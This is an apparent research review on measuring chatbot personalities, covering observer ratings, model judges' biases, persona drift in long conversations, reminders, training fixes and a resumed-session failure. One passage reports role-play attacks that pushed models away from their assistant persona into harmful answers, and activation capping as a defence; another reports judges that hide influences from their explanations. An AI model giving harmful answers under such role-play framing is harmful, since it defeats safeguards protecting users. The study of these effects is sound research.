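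Chatbots' self-reports hardly predicted users' experience scores, with correlations from −0.16 to 0.19 across all traits and tasks. Users' ratings of the chatbots' personalities were much better predictors. In travel planning, the experience score correlated 0.76 with rated conscientiousness, 0.71 with rated agreeableness and −0.55 with rated neuroticism. However, the same person supplied both scores, and someone who has just received a good itinerary may call the chatbot organised and kind out of satisfaction. To find out whether personality affects the experience, researchers would need one group of users to rate each chatbot's personality and another to rate the experience.

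Averaging ratings from several observers reduces noise. Huang and Hadfi tried this with language models as observers. They gave 100 GPT-4o characters a level from 1 to 6 on each trait. Each character then talked with 15 other GPT-4o characters playing its friends, relatives or colleagues, who afterwards rated it on a 50-item questionnaire. The characters' self-reports correlated 0.93 to 0.97 with the assigned levels. The observers' average ratings correlated 0.84 to 0.86 with the assigned levels for four traits and 0.55 for openness.

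In a small comparison, people also read the dialogues and rated the characters. Although the self-reports followed the prompt more closely, the human ratings agreed better with the observers' ratings on openness (0.48 against −0.25 for the self-reports), agreeableness (0.85 against 0.63) and neuroticism (0.42 against 0.22). On extraversion, the human ratings agreed about equally well with both.

Five to seven observers were enough to get most of the benefit of averaging. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between observers. All 15 observers ran on the same model as the character they rated, so the average would still contain any errors they shared.

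### Debates between agents with high and low traits

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, tested whether models could identify assigned traits from a debate. They paired GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model. The pairs debated 100 topics, such as free public transport, with 20 combinations of high and low Big Five traits. Each speaker had four turns of up to about 50 words. The prompt repeated the trait levels before every turn and told the speakers not to mention them.

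Judge models then read all of one speaker's turns and labelled each trait high or low. The researchers told the judges that a human had written the text. They used five judges but left DeepSeek out of the accuracy results because more than 40% of its answers were invalid.

The table shows results for GPT-4o as both speaker and judge in debates against GPT-4o-mini. The last column covers debates in which GPT-4o had no assigned traits.

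| Trait | Correct when assigned high | Correct when assigned low | Average of the two | Labelled high with no assigned traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 98% | 31% | 65% | 100% |
| Conscientiousness | 97% | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Extraversion | 63% | 92% | 78% | 0% |
| Agreeableness | 97% | 57% | 77% | 97% |
| Neuroticism | 31% | 97% | 64% | 3% |

An accuracy of 97% for speakers with high conscientiousness is weak evidence that a judge can detect the trait, because a judge that called every speaker conscientious would score 100% on that group and 0% on speakers with low conscientiousness. Averaging the accuracies for the two groups corrects for this, and the average here is 55%, barely better than guessing.

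The judge was most often right when the assigned level matched GPT-4o's default debating style, which is open, conscientious, agreeable, calm and not very extraverted. The persona's effect therefore has to be measured against that default. Assigning high extraversion raised the share of "high" labels for extraversion from 0% to 63%, but assigning low conscientiousness lowered the share of "high" labels for conscientiousness only from 100% to 87%.

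The judges also disagreed with one another. Their chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was lowest for extraversion, at 0.10 to 0.29, depending on the debate partners and the speaker. For agreeableness it ranged from 0.24 to 0.69. Some of the disagreement is about how strong a trait must be to count as "high". When GPT-4o debated GPT-4o-mini with an assigned high level of extraversion, the GPT-4o judge labelled it extraverted 63% of the time, but a Qwen judge did so only 16% of the time.

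The debate partner also affected the ratings. When GPT-4o debated DeepSeek, the GPT-4o judge recognised high extraversion in only 7% of cases for one speaker and 1% for the other. GPT-4o therefore seemed much less extraverted than it had against GPT-4o-mini, although its instructions were the same.

If a judge fails to recognise a careless debater, the debater may not have sounded careless, or the judge may have missed the signs. Bhandari and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on 1,000 essays by people with known Big Five levels, and its accuracy was only 54% to 59%. An essay may reveal little about its author, so even a perfect judge would make mistakes. But the published figures imply that GPT-4o labelled about 93% of the essay writers high in neuroticism, whereas it seldom gave that label to debaters. Its threshold for that label evidently depends heavily on the kind of text.

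Models can judge personality more accurately when the conversation is designed to reveal it. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model interviewed people and estimated their traits. Its estimates correlated 0.38 to 0.58 with the people's questionnaire scores.

### Scoring dialogue instead of questionnaires

*PsyPlay* offers a way to distinguish the speaker's failures from the judge's. It doubts that characters understand questionnaire items correctly and raises the concern that a model's training, including training towards approved values, influences its answers. Those answers may therefore differ from the personality users meet in conversation.

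The researchers created 132 characters with names, ages, short life histories and trait levels taken from real people's test results. Pairs of characters discussed personal problems, such as feeling neglected by their families. GPT-3.5 then read each dialogue and judged whether a character was high or low in each assigned trait, or answered that it was not sure. The researchers counted a portrayal as successful if the judgement matched the assigned level.

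When GPT-3.5 played the characters, 80% of portrayals succeeded. The rate was 91% for desirable trait levels, such as high agreeableness, and 62% for undesirable ones, such as high neuroticism. In one unsuccessful portrayal, a software developer who was supposed to be rather nervous discussed a distressing subject as calmly as his even-tempered partner.

The researchers then had Higgs-Llama-3 70B, a model trained for role-playing, play the same characters, and kept GPT-3.5 as the judge. The success rate for low agreeableness rose from 46% to 91%, so the judge could recognise disagreeable characters, and GPT-3.5 had often failed to play them. For low conscientiousness, the rate was 49% with both models, so the low rate could be due to the models playing the characters, the judge, or both.

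*PsyPlay* attributes the difference to GPT-3.5's training towards positive values, which the role-playing model, Higgs-Llama-3, did not have. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and practice at role-playing could have made Higgs-Llama-3 better at playing unpleasant characters.

Three graduate students in computer science checked the judge, GPT-3.5, on a separate set of 200 dialogues. They agreed with it on 88% of 567 trait judgements, ranging from 79% for extraversion to 93% for agreeableness. The agreeableness figure is less impressive because 130 of the 146 cases had a high assigned level, so calling every character agreeable would have matched the assigned level 89% of the time.

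### Role, style and setting

An observer may also attribute to personality what comes from another part of the prompt. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, tested this by varying three parts independently:

- **Personality:** a high level of one Big Five trait, or no trait
- **Role:** a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop, or a customer there
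- **Style:** as emotional as possible, as rational as possible, or no instruction

GPT-5.2 produced 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the speaker's traits from 1 to 5. The table shows how much of the variance in the English ratings each part of the prompt explained. The rest comes from interactions between the parts and random variation.

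| Rated trait | Personality | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Style affected ratings of conscientiousness far more than an instruction to be "efficient, organized, planful, reliable, responsible, and thorough" did. This does not show that style always matters more, because the study compared the emotional style with its opposite but compared a high level of each trait only with no instruction. A model that is already conscientious by default has little room to become more so, and adding a low level of each trait would probably have increased the effect of personality.

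Roles sometimes hid the assigned personality. The salespeople had similar profiles whichever trait the researchers assigned, except when it was neuroticism. Without an assigned trait, salespeople and customers seemed more conscientious and less open than chat partners, probably because buying a microwave involves more planning and less exploring than a casual chat.

Two of the published dialogues show the effect of a style instruction. Both are casual chats with a character called Alice, who has no assigned trait. With the emotional style, Alice soon says that she feels lonely and invisible, and her hands shake as she texts her sister. With the rational style, she helps her friend plan Monday, with checkpoints at 11:00 and 16:00. The first Alice seems neurotic and the second conscientious. The instruction covered only how Alice expressed herself, but it also changed what happened to her.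 Emotional chat raised the neuroticism ratings less in Japanese.

English and Japanese ratings were otherwise similar. Nagao and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3-mini rate the English dialogues. The two judges' ratings correlated at 0.90 for neuroticism and between 0.76 and 0.82 for three other traits, but only at 0.50 for agreeableness. They did not collect human ratings, and the researchers describe the scores as estimates of perceived personality.

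Han and colleagues ran an experiment on Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. They gave each chatbot a high or low level of one trait and had it talk with a chatbot that had no persona. The conversations took place in four settings that differed socially and emotionally: cheerful small talk, an angry dispute over a refund, a calm discussion about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone sad.

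A model judge's ratings differed most clearly between high and low levels in the small talk and the discussion about art. The differences were smaller or only partial in the dispute and when the chatbot comforted someone. Han and colleagues interpret this variation as adaptation, but their prompt told the judge what the setting was, so the judge may have applied different standards in different settings. Similarly, a person who expects buyers in a dispute to be harsh may not rate a harsh buyer as disagreeable.

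Two other measures, which didn't take the setting into account, only partly match the judge's ratings. A classifier trained to detect personality in text also separated the levels best in small talk, but did less well in the discussion about art. Word counts hardly changed between settings. Chatbots with high agreeableness scored between 10.3 and 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four settings, even while arguing over a refund, compared with 4.6 or 4.7 for those with low agreeableness. The evidence that the chatbots themselves adapted is therefore weaker than the judge's ratings suggest.

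The traits also affected some decisions. Agreeable buyers gradually gave up more than 40% of the refund, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. In the art discussion, extraverted chatbots reached agreement 80% of the time and introverted ones 40%. All the agreement rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten conversations per condition, so this difference could be due to chance.

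### What influences a judge

Many judges receive nearly the same description of a trait as the speakers they rate. Nagao and colleagues told their conscientious speakers to be organized and reliable, and had their judge look for someone "organized, detail-oriented, reliable". Han and colleagues described extraverts as sociable, talkative and assertive in the prompts for both speaker and judge. A speaker that acts out these adjectives in every line will get a high score, but one that shows conscientiousness more quietly, for example by remembering what a friend said earlier, may not.

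The length of a reply can also influence a judge. Contreras found that language models' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People evidently paid more attention to other things, such as whether the extra words were necessary.

Names can also affect ratings, and most personas have names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that models gave lower ratings for self-discipline when names suggested that a text's author belonged to any of four ethnic minorities. A persona's surname could therefore affect its conscientiousness rating.

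Asking judges to explain their ratings doesn't reliably reveal such influences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models that compared texts accompanied by irrelevant details, such as the author's age or education. These details influenced subjective judgements more, yet the models mentioned them in only about 2% of their explanations for those judgements. Gender labels had almost no effect, so researchers have to test each detail separately.

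Judges' scores may also be less precise than they look. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) warns that numerical scores from model judges are unreliable for fine distinctions, and uses a judge only to sort answers into three groups. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), one of the researchers and a model judge gave the same Big Five score in 62% of cases and came within one point of each other in 88%. Agreement within one point is fairly easy to reach on a five-point scale, since a judge who always answers 3 is that close to every score except 1 and 5.

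Human raters have some of the same weaknesses. They may mistake satisfaction for kindness, as the travellers in Zou and colleagues' study could have done, and they share many of the stereotypes that models learn from human writing.

### What agreement between people and models would settle

If a model's ratings closely matched users' ratings in a given kind of conversation, developers could test hundreds of personas without recruiting hundreds of people. Zou and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 80% of their conversations, together with users' ratings, and tested it on the rest. Its ratings correlated 0.77 with users' ratings for agreeableness and 0.52 for conscientiousness, but only 0.28 for extraversion. The trained model could therefore replace users better for some traits than for others, at least in these five tasks.

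A convincing comparison needs similar numbers of high and low cases, statistics that correct for chance, and human raters who don't know the assigned levels. It also has to cover each trait separately, because agreement can vary between traits. In Contreras's study, people's ratings correlated 0.63 with model judges' ratings for guardedness, but only 0.25 for deference.

Agreement between human and model judges would not show that their impression reflects a trait, because both read the same transcript and neither sees how the chatbot behaves elsewhere. They would probably agree that the emotional Alice is anxious, and they would be right about how she comes across in that conversation. But her anxiety came from a one-sentence instruction about style, and the rational Alice doesn't share it.

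To show that observers see more than the style of one conversation, different observers would have to rate the same persona in different situations. Zou and colleagues used each set of adjectives in five tasks, with a different user each time, so their data would allow a test. The users who met a persona as an interviewer, a travel planner and a teacher would have to give it similar ratings, and rate it differently from other personas in the same jobs. Zou and colleagues published the correlations with self-reports for each task, but they didn't compare users' ratings of the same persona across tasks in the published results.

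## Long-conversation studies: how far a persona lasts

In Zou and colleagues' study, users rated each chatbot after eight or nine turns, but someone may talk to a tutoring or companion chatbot for hours, on many days. A persona can last until the end of one long conversation, return in a new conversation that starts from an empty transcript, or carry over from one kind of task to another, such as from small talk to writing an essay. A chatbot that keeps its persona in one of these ways may not keep it in the others.

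Persona drift is a chatbot's gradual departure from its assigned persona during a conversation. Most research on long conversations studies drift, so it tests whether a persona lasts within one conversation.

### Asking the same questions off the record

A simple way to look for drift is to ask the chatbot the same questions at different points in a conversation. The questions have to stay off the record, because an answer left in the transcript would remind the chatbot of its character. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, describe a procedure for simulated clients who seek advice:

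1. Before the conversation, give the model its persona prompt and ask three fixed questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life.
2. Before a later turn, send the same persona prompt and the conversation so far in a separate request, and ask the questions again.
3. Leave the answers out of the real conversation, which continues as if nobody had asked.
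4. Convert each answer into an embedding and compare it with the embedding of the answer from turn zero.

The drift at turn t is:

drift = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

Here e₀ and eₜ are the embeddings of the two answers, and cos is their cosine similarity. Drift is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Luo and Laban set the temperature to 0, so little of the difference comes from randomness.

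Suppose the persona is an anxious teacher who relies on her sister. The table contains invented answers to the question about stress. Each answer's embedding has two numbers instead of the usual hundreds or thousands.

| Turn | Answer | Embedding | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I ring my sister and talk until I calm down." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| 5 | "I call my sister, usually for an hour." | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 |
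| 10 | "Break the problem into steps and focus on what you can control." | (0, 1) | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |

The small change at turn 5 is a rewording. At turn 10, the teacher sounds like an assistant giving advice. Luo and Laban summarise a whole conversation by taking the area under the drift curve. Here, that area is 0.1 for the first five turns and 1.1 for the next five, or 1.2 in total.

The score measures how far an answer has moved, but not in which direction. "I go running alone" might also score 0.40, although it would suggest a different change in the character. A client who has just received good advice might also have a reason to cope differently. A model that portrays a reserved character as chatty throughout has no drift, because its answers are compared with its own first answer.

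Direct questions can also miss changes in behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by members of the same team in which models kept answering direct questions in line with the persona while it faded from their unprompted behaviour. The teacher, for example, could keep saying that she rings her sister while her replies shrink to a few words.

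### Drift within eight rounds

Luo and Laban's procedure follows one by Li, Liu and colleagues in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). In that study, two copies of a model talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a probe question and had a short program score the answer. To test the instruction to always reply in French, for example, they asked what a tourist should do in London, and the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

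In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the average score for following the assigned instruction fell over the eight rounds. The model also gradually took on its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Only one of the study's five categories of instructions concerned the chatbot's character. The others covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and memorised facts. Later papers cite the study as evidence of persona drift, but it is better evidence that models stop following instructions in general.

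Li and colleagues proposed that the cause is attention decay. When a language model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers found that the total weight on the initial instruction stayed about level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the model spread its attention evenly, the instruction's share would instead fall a little with every token. A 100-token instruction would receive 10% of the weight after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the decay, and the partner's messages seem to contribute to it.

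As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that attention and obedience fell together. Their published example also covers just one of the many attention heads that compute such weights, in a smaller model with seven billion parameters.

Split-softmax, the proposed remedy for drift, partly tests the attention explanation. It raises the instruction's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instruction better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. Early in the conversation, split-softmax worked better than repeating the instruction before the partner's messages, but later it worked worse. These results fit the attention explanation, but strengthening an instruction might reduce drift even if something else caused it.

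In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave GPT-3.5 either a "creative" persona, high on all of the Big Five traits, or an "analytical" one, low on all of them. Each character answered the Big Five Inventory before and after writing a personal story of about 800 words. In the interactive version, the character wrote its story in response to one by a character with the opposite persona. This was a single one-sided exchange, so the study provides little evidence about long conversations.

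After writing a story, the analytical characters scored higher on all five traits, closer to the creative characters. But the rise was larger when they wrote alone than when they responded to a creative character, so a partner's influence can't explain it. Writing a story was enough to weaken the persona, which fits other evidence that earlier text in a conversation can change test scores.

Word use gave a different result. A classifier based on counts of word categories told the personas apart 98.5% of the time when they wrote alone, but only 66% of the time when they wrote in response to each other. The creative personas adapted their wording more than the analytical ones, even though the creative personas' questionnaire scores stayed steady and the analytical personas' scores were less stable. Some of this convergence may come from subject matter, because a story written in response to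 another is likely to share its topics.

### Drift from the default persona

The default assistant persona can drift too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this from the internal activity of three open models, without asking the models probe questions. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged its internal activity over its replies in each role. They subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave a direction in the model's internal activity that they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like the model's internal state is.

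The direction affects behaviour as well as reflecting it. When the researchers pushed a model away from the assistant end, it was more likely to take on a role fully. Qwen 3 32B normally answered as a language model when asked about its origins, even in the role of an economist, but after a push it described being born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models had no system prompt. They drifted only slightly while helping with code or writing and stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

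A reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a slow slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. A model that has left the usual range while discussing a user's grief might therefore return as soon as the user asks about a spreadsheet. This looks more like the variation between situations that Whole Trait Theory predicts than like a persona wearing off. However, users' messages also depend on the earlier conversation, so a slower influence could be acting through them.

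Distance from the assistant does not measure personality. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. In an experiment with one role-playing turn followed by a harmful request, the first reply's position relative to the assistant correlated 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to that request.

The researchers also used the axis to prevent drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. Whenever the model's activity falls below that minimum, the method adds just enough of the assistant direction to bring it back up. This cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

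### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied 20-turn conversations in which models debated controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started out similar to other models' replies but gradually moved towards their own region of an embedding space. Ko and Geiping compare these regions to attractors, the states that a physical system settles into. When they repeated selected debates with different random seeds, the replies ended in similar regions. Different models' replies also moved apart when neither speaker had a side to defend.

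To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies, where spread is the average squared distance from the centre. Their scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they interpret any value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two groups is the sum of both spreads and the squared distance between the centres, so the score simplifies to:

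score = 1 + (spread of the other model + squared distance between centres) / own spread

The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2. The repeated debates are better evidence that each model has its own region.

In debates between different models, Claude Haiku changed relatively little and drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion itself, whereas GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. The debaters had a side to argue but no persona, so these results describe the models' own styles. Like the debates between models with assigned traits, they show that a chatbot's partner can affect how stable it appears.

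### When and how to remind a model of its persona

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in September 2026, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models played students with moderate or severe ADHD who told a friend about their school day. The study covered 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, four judge models that hadn't seen the persona rated those turns on 18 symptoms, such as distractibility, for a total score between 0 and 54.

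Some students received reminders at fixed times, and others only when their symptom score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first value. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8, when reminders could begin.

| Reminder | First score | Final score | Slower decline by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona", at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
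| "Remember your persona", after a change | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona again, at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona again, after a change | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours, after a change | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, the students lost nearly three quarters of their rated symptoms, although the system prompt still contained the persona. This is strong evidence that a persona's behaviour can fade in recent models even while its description stays in the prompt. Part of the fall may have come from the conversation, because a student who has already described the day's lessons has fewer lapses of attention left to report. Leins and colleagues left out students with mild or no ADHD because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. Those students may drift little because they are already close to the model's default behaviour.

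Reminding students only after they had drifted past the threshold did not work better overall than reminding them at fixed times. It also didn't reduce the number of reminders, since students crossed the threshold so often that they typically received at least as many.

In the most successful method, a separate model compared the student's current rating on each symptom with its first rating, then wrote a few sentences about what to show more or less of. The judges scored the same 18 symptoms, so these instructions in effect coached the student for the test. That is useful to a developer who wants those behaviours, but it doesn't show that the rest of the character lasted. Symptoms still fell by 7.7 points on average, mostly before the first reminder.

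### Training and transcript labels

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* tests a remedy that changes the model instead of the prompt. Besides checking a speaker's lines against each other, the researchers used two measures that compare a conversation with the persona:

- **Prompt-to-line consistency:** the share of replies that a judge model finds compatible with the persona prompt.
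- **Question-and-answer consistency:** how often the answers to questions about the persona are the same when a model infers them from the conversation so far as when it takes them from the prompt.

A simulated patient with social anxiety who grows enthusiastic about large parties would lose points on the question-and-answer measure, even if no single line openly contradicted the persona.

Researchers had three small open models play a chat partner, a student and a patient in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. In open-ended conversation, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.99 for agreement between its own lines but only 0.62 for agreement with the persona. It had settled into a consistent character that differed from the assigned one, even though the researchers reminded it of its role at every step.

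They then trained the Llama model with reinforcement learning, using the judge's prompt-to-line scores as rewards. Those scores rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and stayed high in longer conversations. The same judge provided the rewards and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from learning what the judge accepts, although human ratings also improved. The researchers warn that this reward may penalise justified changes in a persona. Some simulated patients recover implausibly after a few kind words, but a realistic patient does sometimes respond to help.

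Some apparent drift comes from how transcripts are labelled. Chat models learn to treat one speaker in a transcript as the user and the other as the assistant. If two models receive the same transcript with the same labels, one of them may treat its partner's lines as its own and begin to echo the partner. For example, a model playing a client may start to give advice. Luo and Laban gave each model a transcript that correctly labelled which lines were its own and which were its partner's. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. Drift on the three questions also fell, by 0.006 to 0.042, though the smallest of these reductions could be due to chance. Researchers who use two chatbots to study personality should therefore rule out mislabelled transcripts before they attribute echoing to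 a weak persona.

### Different kinds of task

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) compared persona consistency across questionnaires, essays, social media posts and chat. Five open models played characters with an assigned mood, occupation, political position or set of Big Five traits. The conversations were very short, with one reply in one version and two in the other. The study therefore compares types of task but provides almost no evidence of how long a persona lasts.

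GPT-4o labelled each response in the essays, posts and chats, for example as extraverted or introverted. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the labels, scaled so that 0 means every response had the same label and 1 means the labels were evenly split. If nine out of ten responses are labelled extraverted and one introverted, the entropy is 0.47. A neutral response counts partly towards both labels.

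Characters were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and posts, and less consistent in chat. A question about favourite music gives a character little chance to show its politics, so many of the inconsistent replies probably showed no sign of the persona rather than contradicting it. In chat, assigned characteristics were not significantly more consistent than unassigned ones. The second reply improved consistency slightly, perhaps because it gave the characters more room to express themselves.

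Low entropy doesn't show that a model followed its persona. In all five models, the Big Five labels were more consistent when the persona specified only an occupation than when it specified the traits. For Qwen 2.5 32B, for instance, entropy was 0.15 with only an occupation and 0.25 with assigned traits. Without assigned traits, the models mostly came across as agreeable, conscientious and open, and some of their other traits came from stereotypes about occupations. The models kept less reliably to personas that called for antagonism or carelessness.

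Reusens and colleagues also calculated entropy separately for each kind of task and then averaged the results. A character that seemed extraverted in every essay and introverted in every chat would therefore get a perfect score of 0. The study shows which tasks produce consistent responses, but not whether the same trait appears in all of them. To test that, researchers would have to compare the labels between tasks.

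### Repeated decisions

In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas last through 102 days of simulated trading. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini, played overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investors. Each day, a model received its persona, news about one stock and the result of its previous decision, then chose to buy, hold or sell. The researchers ran each persona five times to compare separate runs as well as different days.

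In all 24 comparisons, models with a persona acted significantly differently from the same models without one. But a persona could persist as a very crude rule. As an overconfident investor, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought Tesla on every day of all five runs. Its choices were perfectly consistent over time and between runs, but the single rule "always buy" would produce the same result.

GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem. Its overconfident investor varied its actions, but its returns differed widely across five runs with the same persona and the same news about Tesla, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The persona affected each run but did not produce a recognisable way of investing.

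A lasting tendency should also show in how the investor responds to events. The researchers' test assumed that a loss-averse investor would become more likely to hold after a loss than after a gain. None of the models with a loss-averse persona showed this pattern significantly more than models without a persona. Their behavior did differ from that of the models without a persona, but not in the way that would best distinguish loss aversion from general caution.

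### Resumed conversations

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the incident to the software around the model, which sent the earlier conversation again when it resumed a session but left out the persona. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault to find out what kept the persona in place.

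In these tests, the agent ran between one and 15 automated checks before a person wrote to it. When the software sent the persona at every turn, the agent failed in none of 20 sessions. When the software sent it only at the start, the agent failed in 37 of 40, for example by treating Paul as somebody else or replying with only the code for an automated check. The number of checks did not clearly affect the failure rate. Restoring the persona before the person's message prevented the failure in all ten sessions where it was tried.

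Losing the persona prompt didn't always have this effect. If the agent had just had a conversation with a person, and that conversation contained many details of the persona, it continued as Paul in all 20 sessions without the prompt, so the transcript could sustain the character for at least one more turn.

In normal conversation, a user might also have no reason to suspect that the persona was gone. When the person's message no longer addressed the agent as Paul, the agent replied without obvious confusion, but then identified itself as Claude in all ten cases.

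This study covers one model and one persona, and it tested who the agent claimed to be, not its traits. The agent also kept the transcript, so the study did not test separate conversations. Research on separate conversations has mostly used self-reports or short tasks, and in that research steadier self-reports did not come with steadier behaviour. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* leaves consistency over several sessions to future work.

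### What endurance would prove

A chatbot whose prompt contains "you are extremely talkative" might write long replies at turn 1, at turn 500 and in a new conversation a month later. If the software sends that sentence with every request, the sentence alone could produce this consistency, just as it could produce agreement across methods.

A persona that lasts in this way is still an achievement. The student personas in Leins and colleagues' study faded even though they were still in the prompt, so a persona that stayed the same under those conditions would show that the model could maintain it despite its own defaults and its partner's influence. Developers need to know whether a persona can do this.

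Fraile Navarro's experiment shows that removing the persona tells us more about the model itself. If the behaviour stops, it depended on the prompt, but if it continues, the transcript may be sustaining it, because a model's earlier long replies can lead it to produce another. A researcher has to rule this out by starting a new conversation without the persona or the transcript. Any behaviour that still remains must come from the model's training.

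Lu and colleagues' models had no system prompt, so the default assistant persona, which lasted through conversations about code, must have come from training. Its persistence is better evidence of a disposition than the persistence of a character that a prompt describes at every turn. However, a disposition to act as an assistant isn't the same as a particular level of each Big Five trait.

The Assistant Axis also provides a different kind of evidence from a long run of consistent replies, because it doesn't depend on the model's description of itself and experiments that shifted the model along it changed the model's behaviour. But an internal direction can reflect only the current prompt. If a direction for talkativeness were active only when the prompt included the word "talkative", measuring it would only detect the instruction inside the model. The direction would be evidence of a trait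 if the model stayed in a characteristic range along it in new conversations without a persona, and if the model's position in that range predicted how much it talked.
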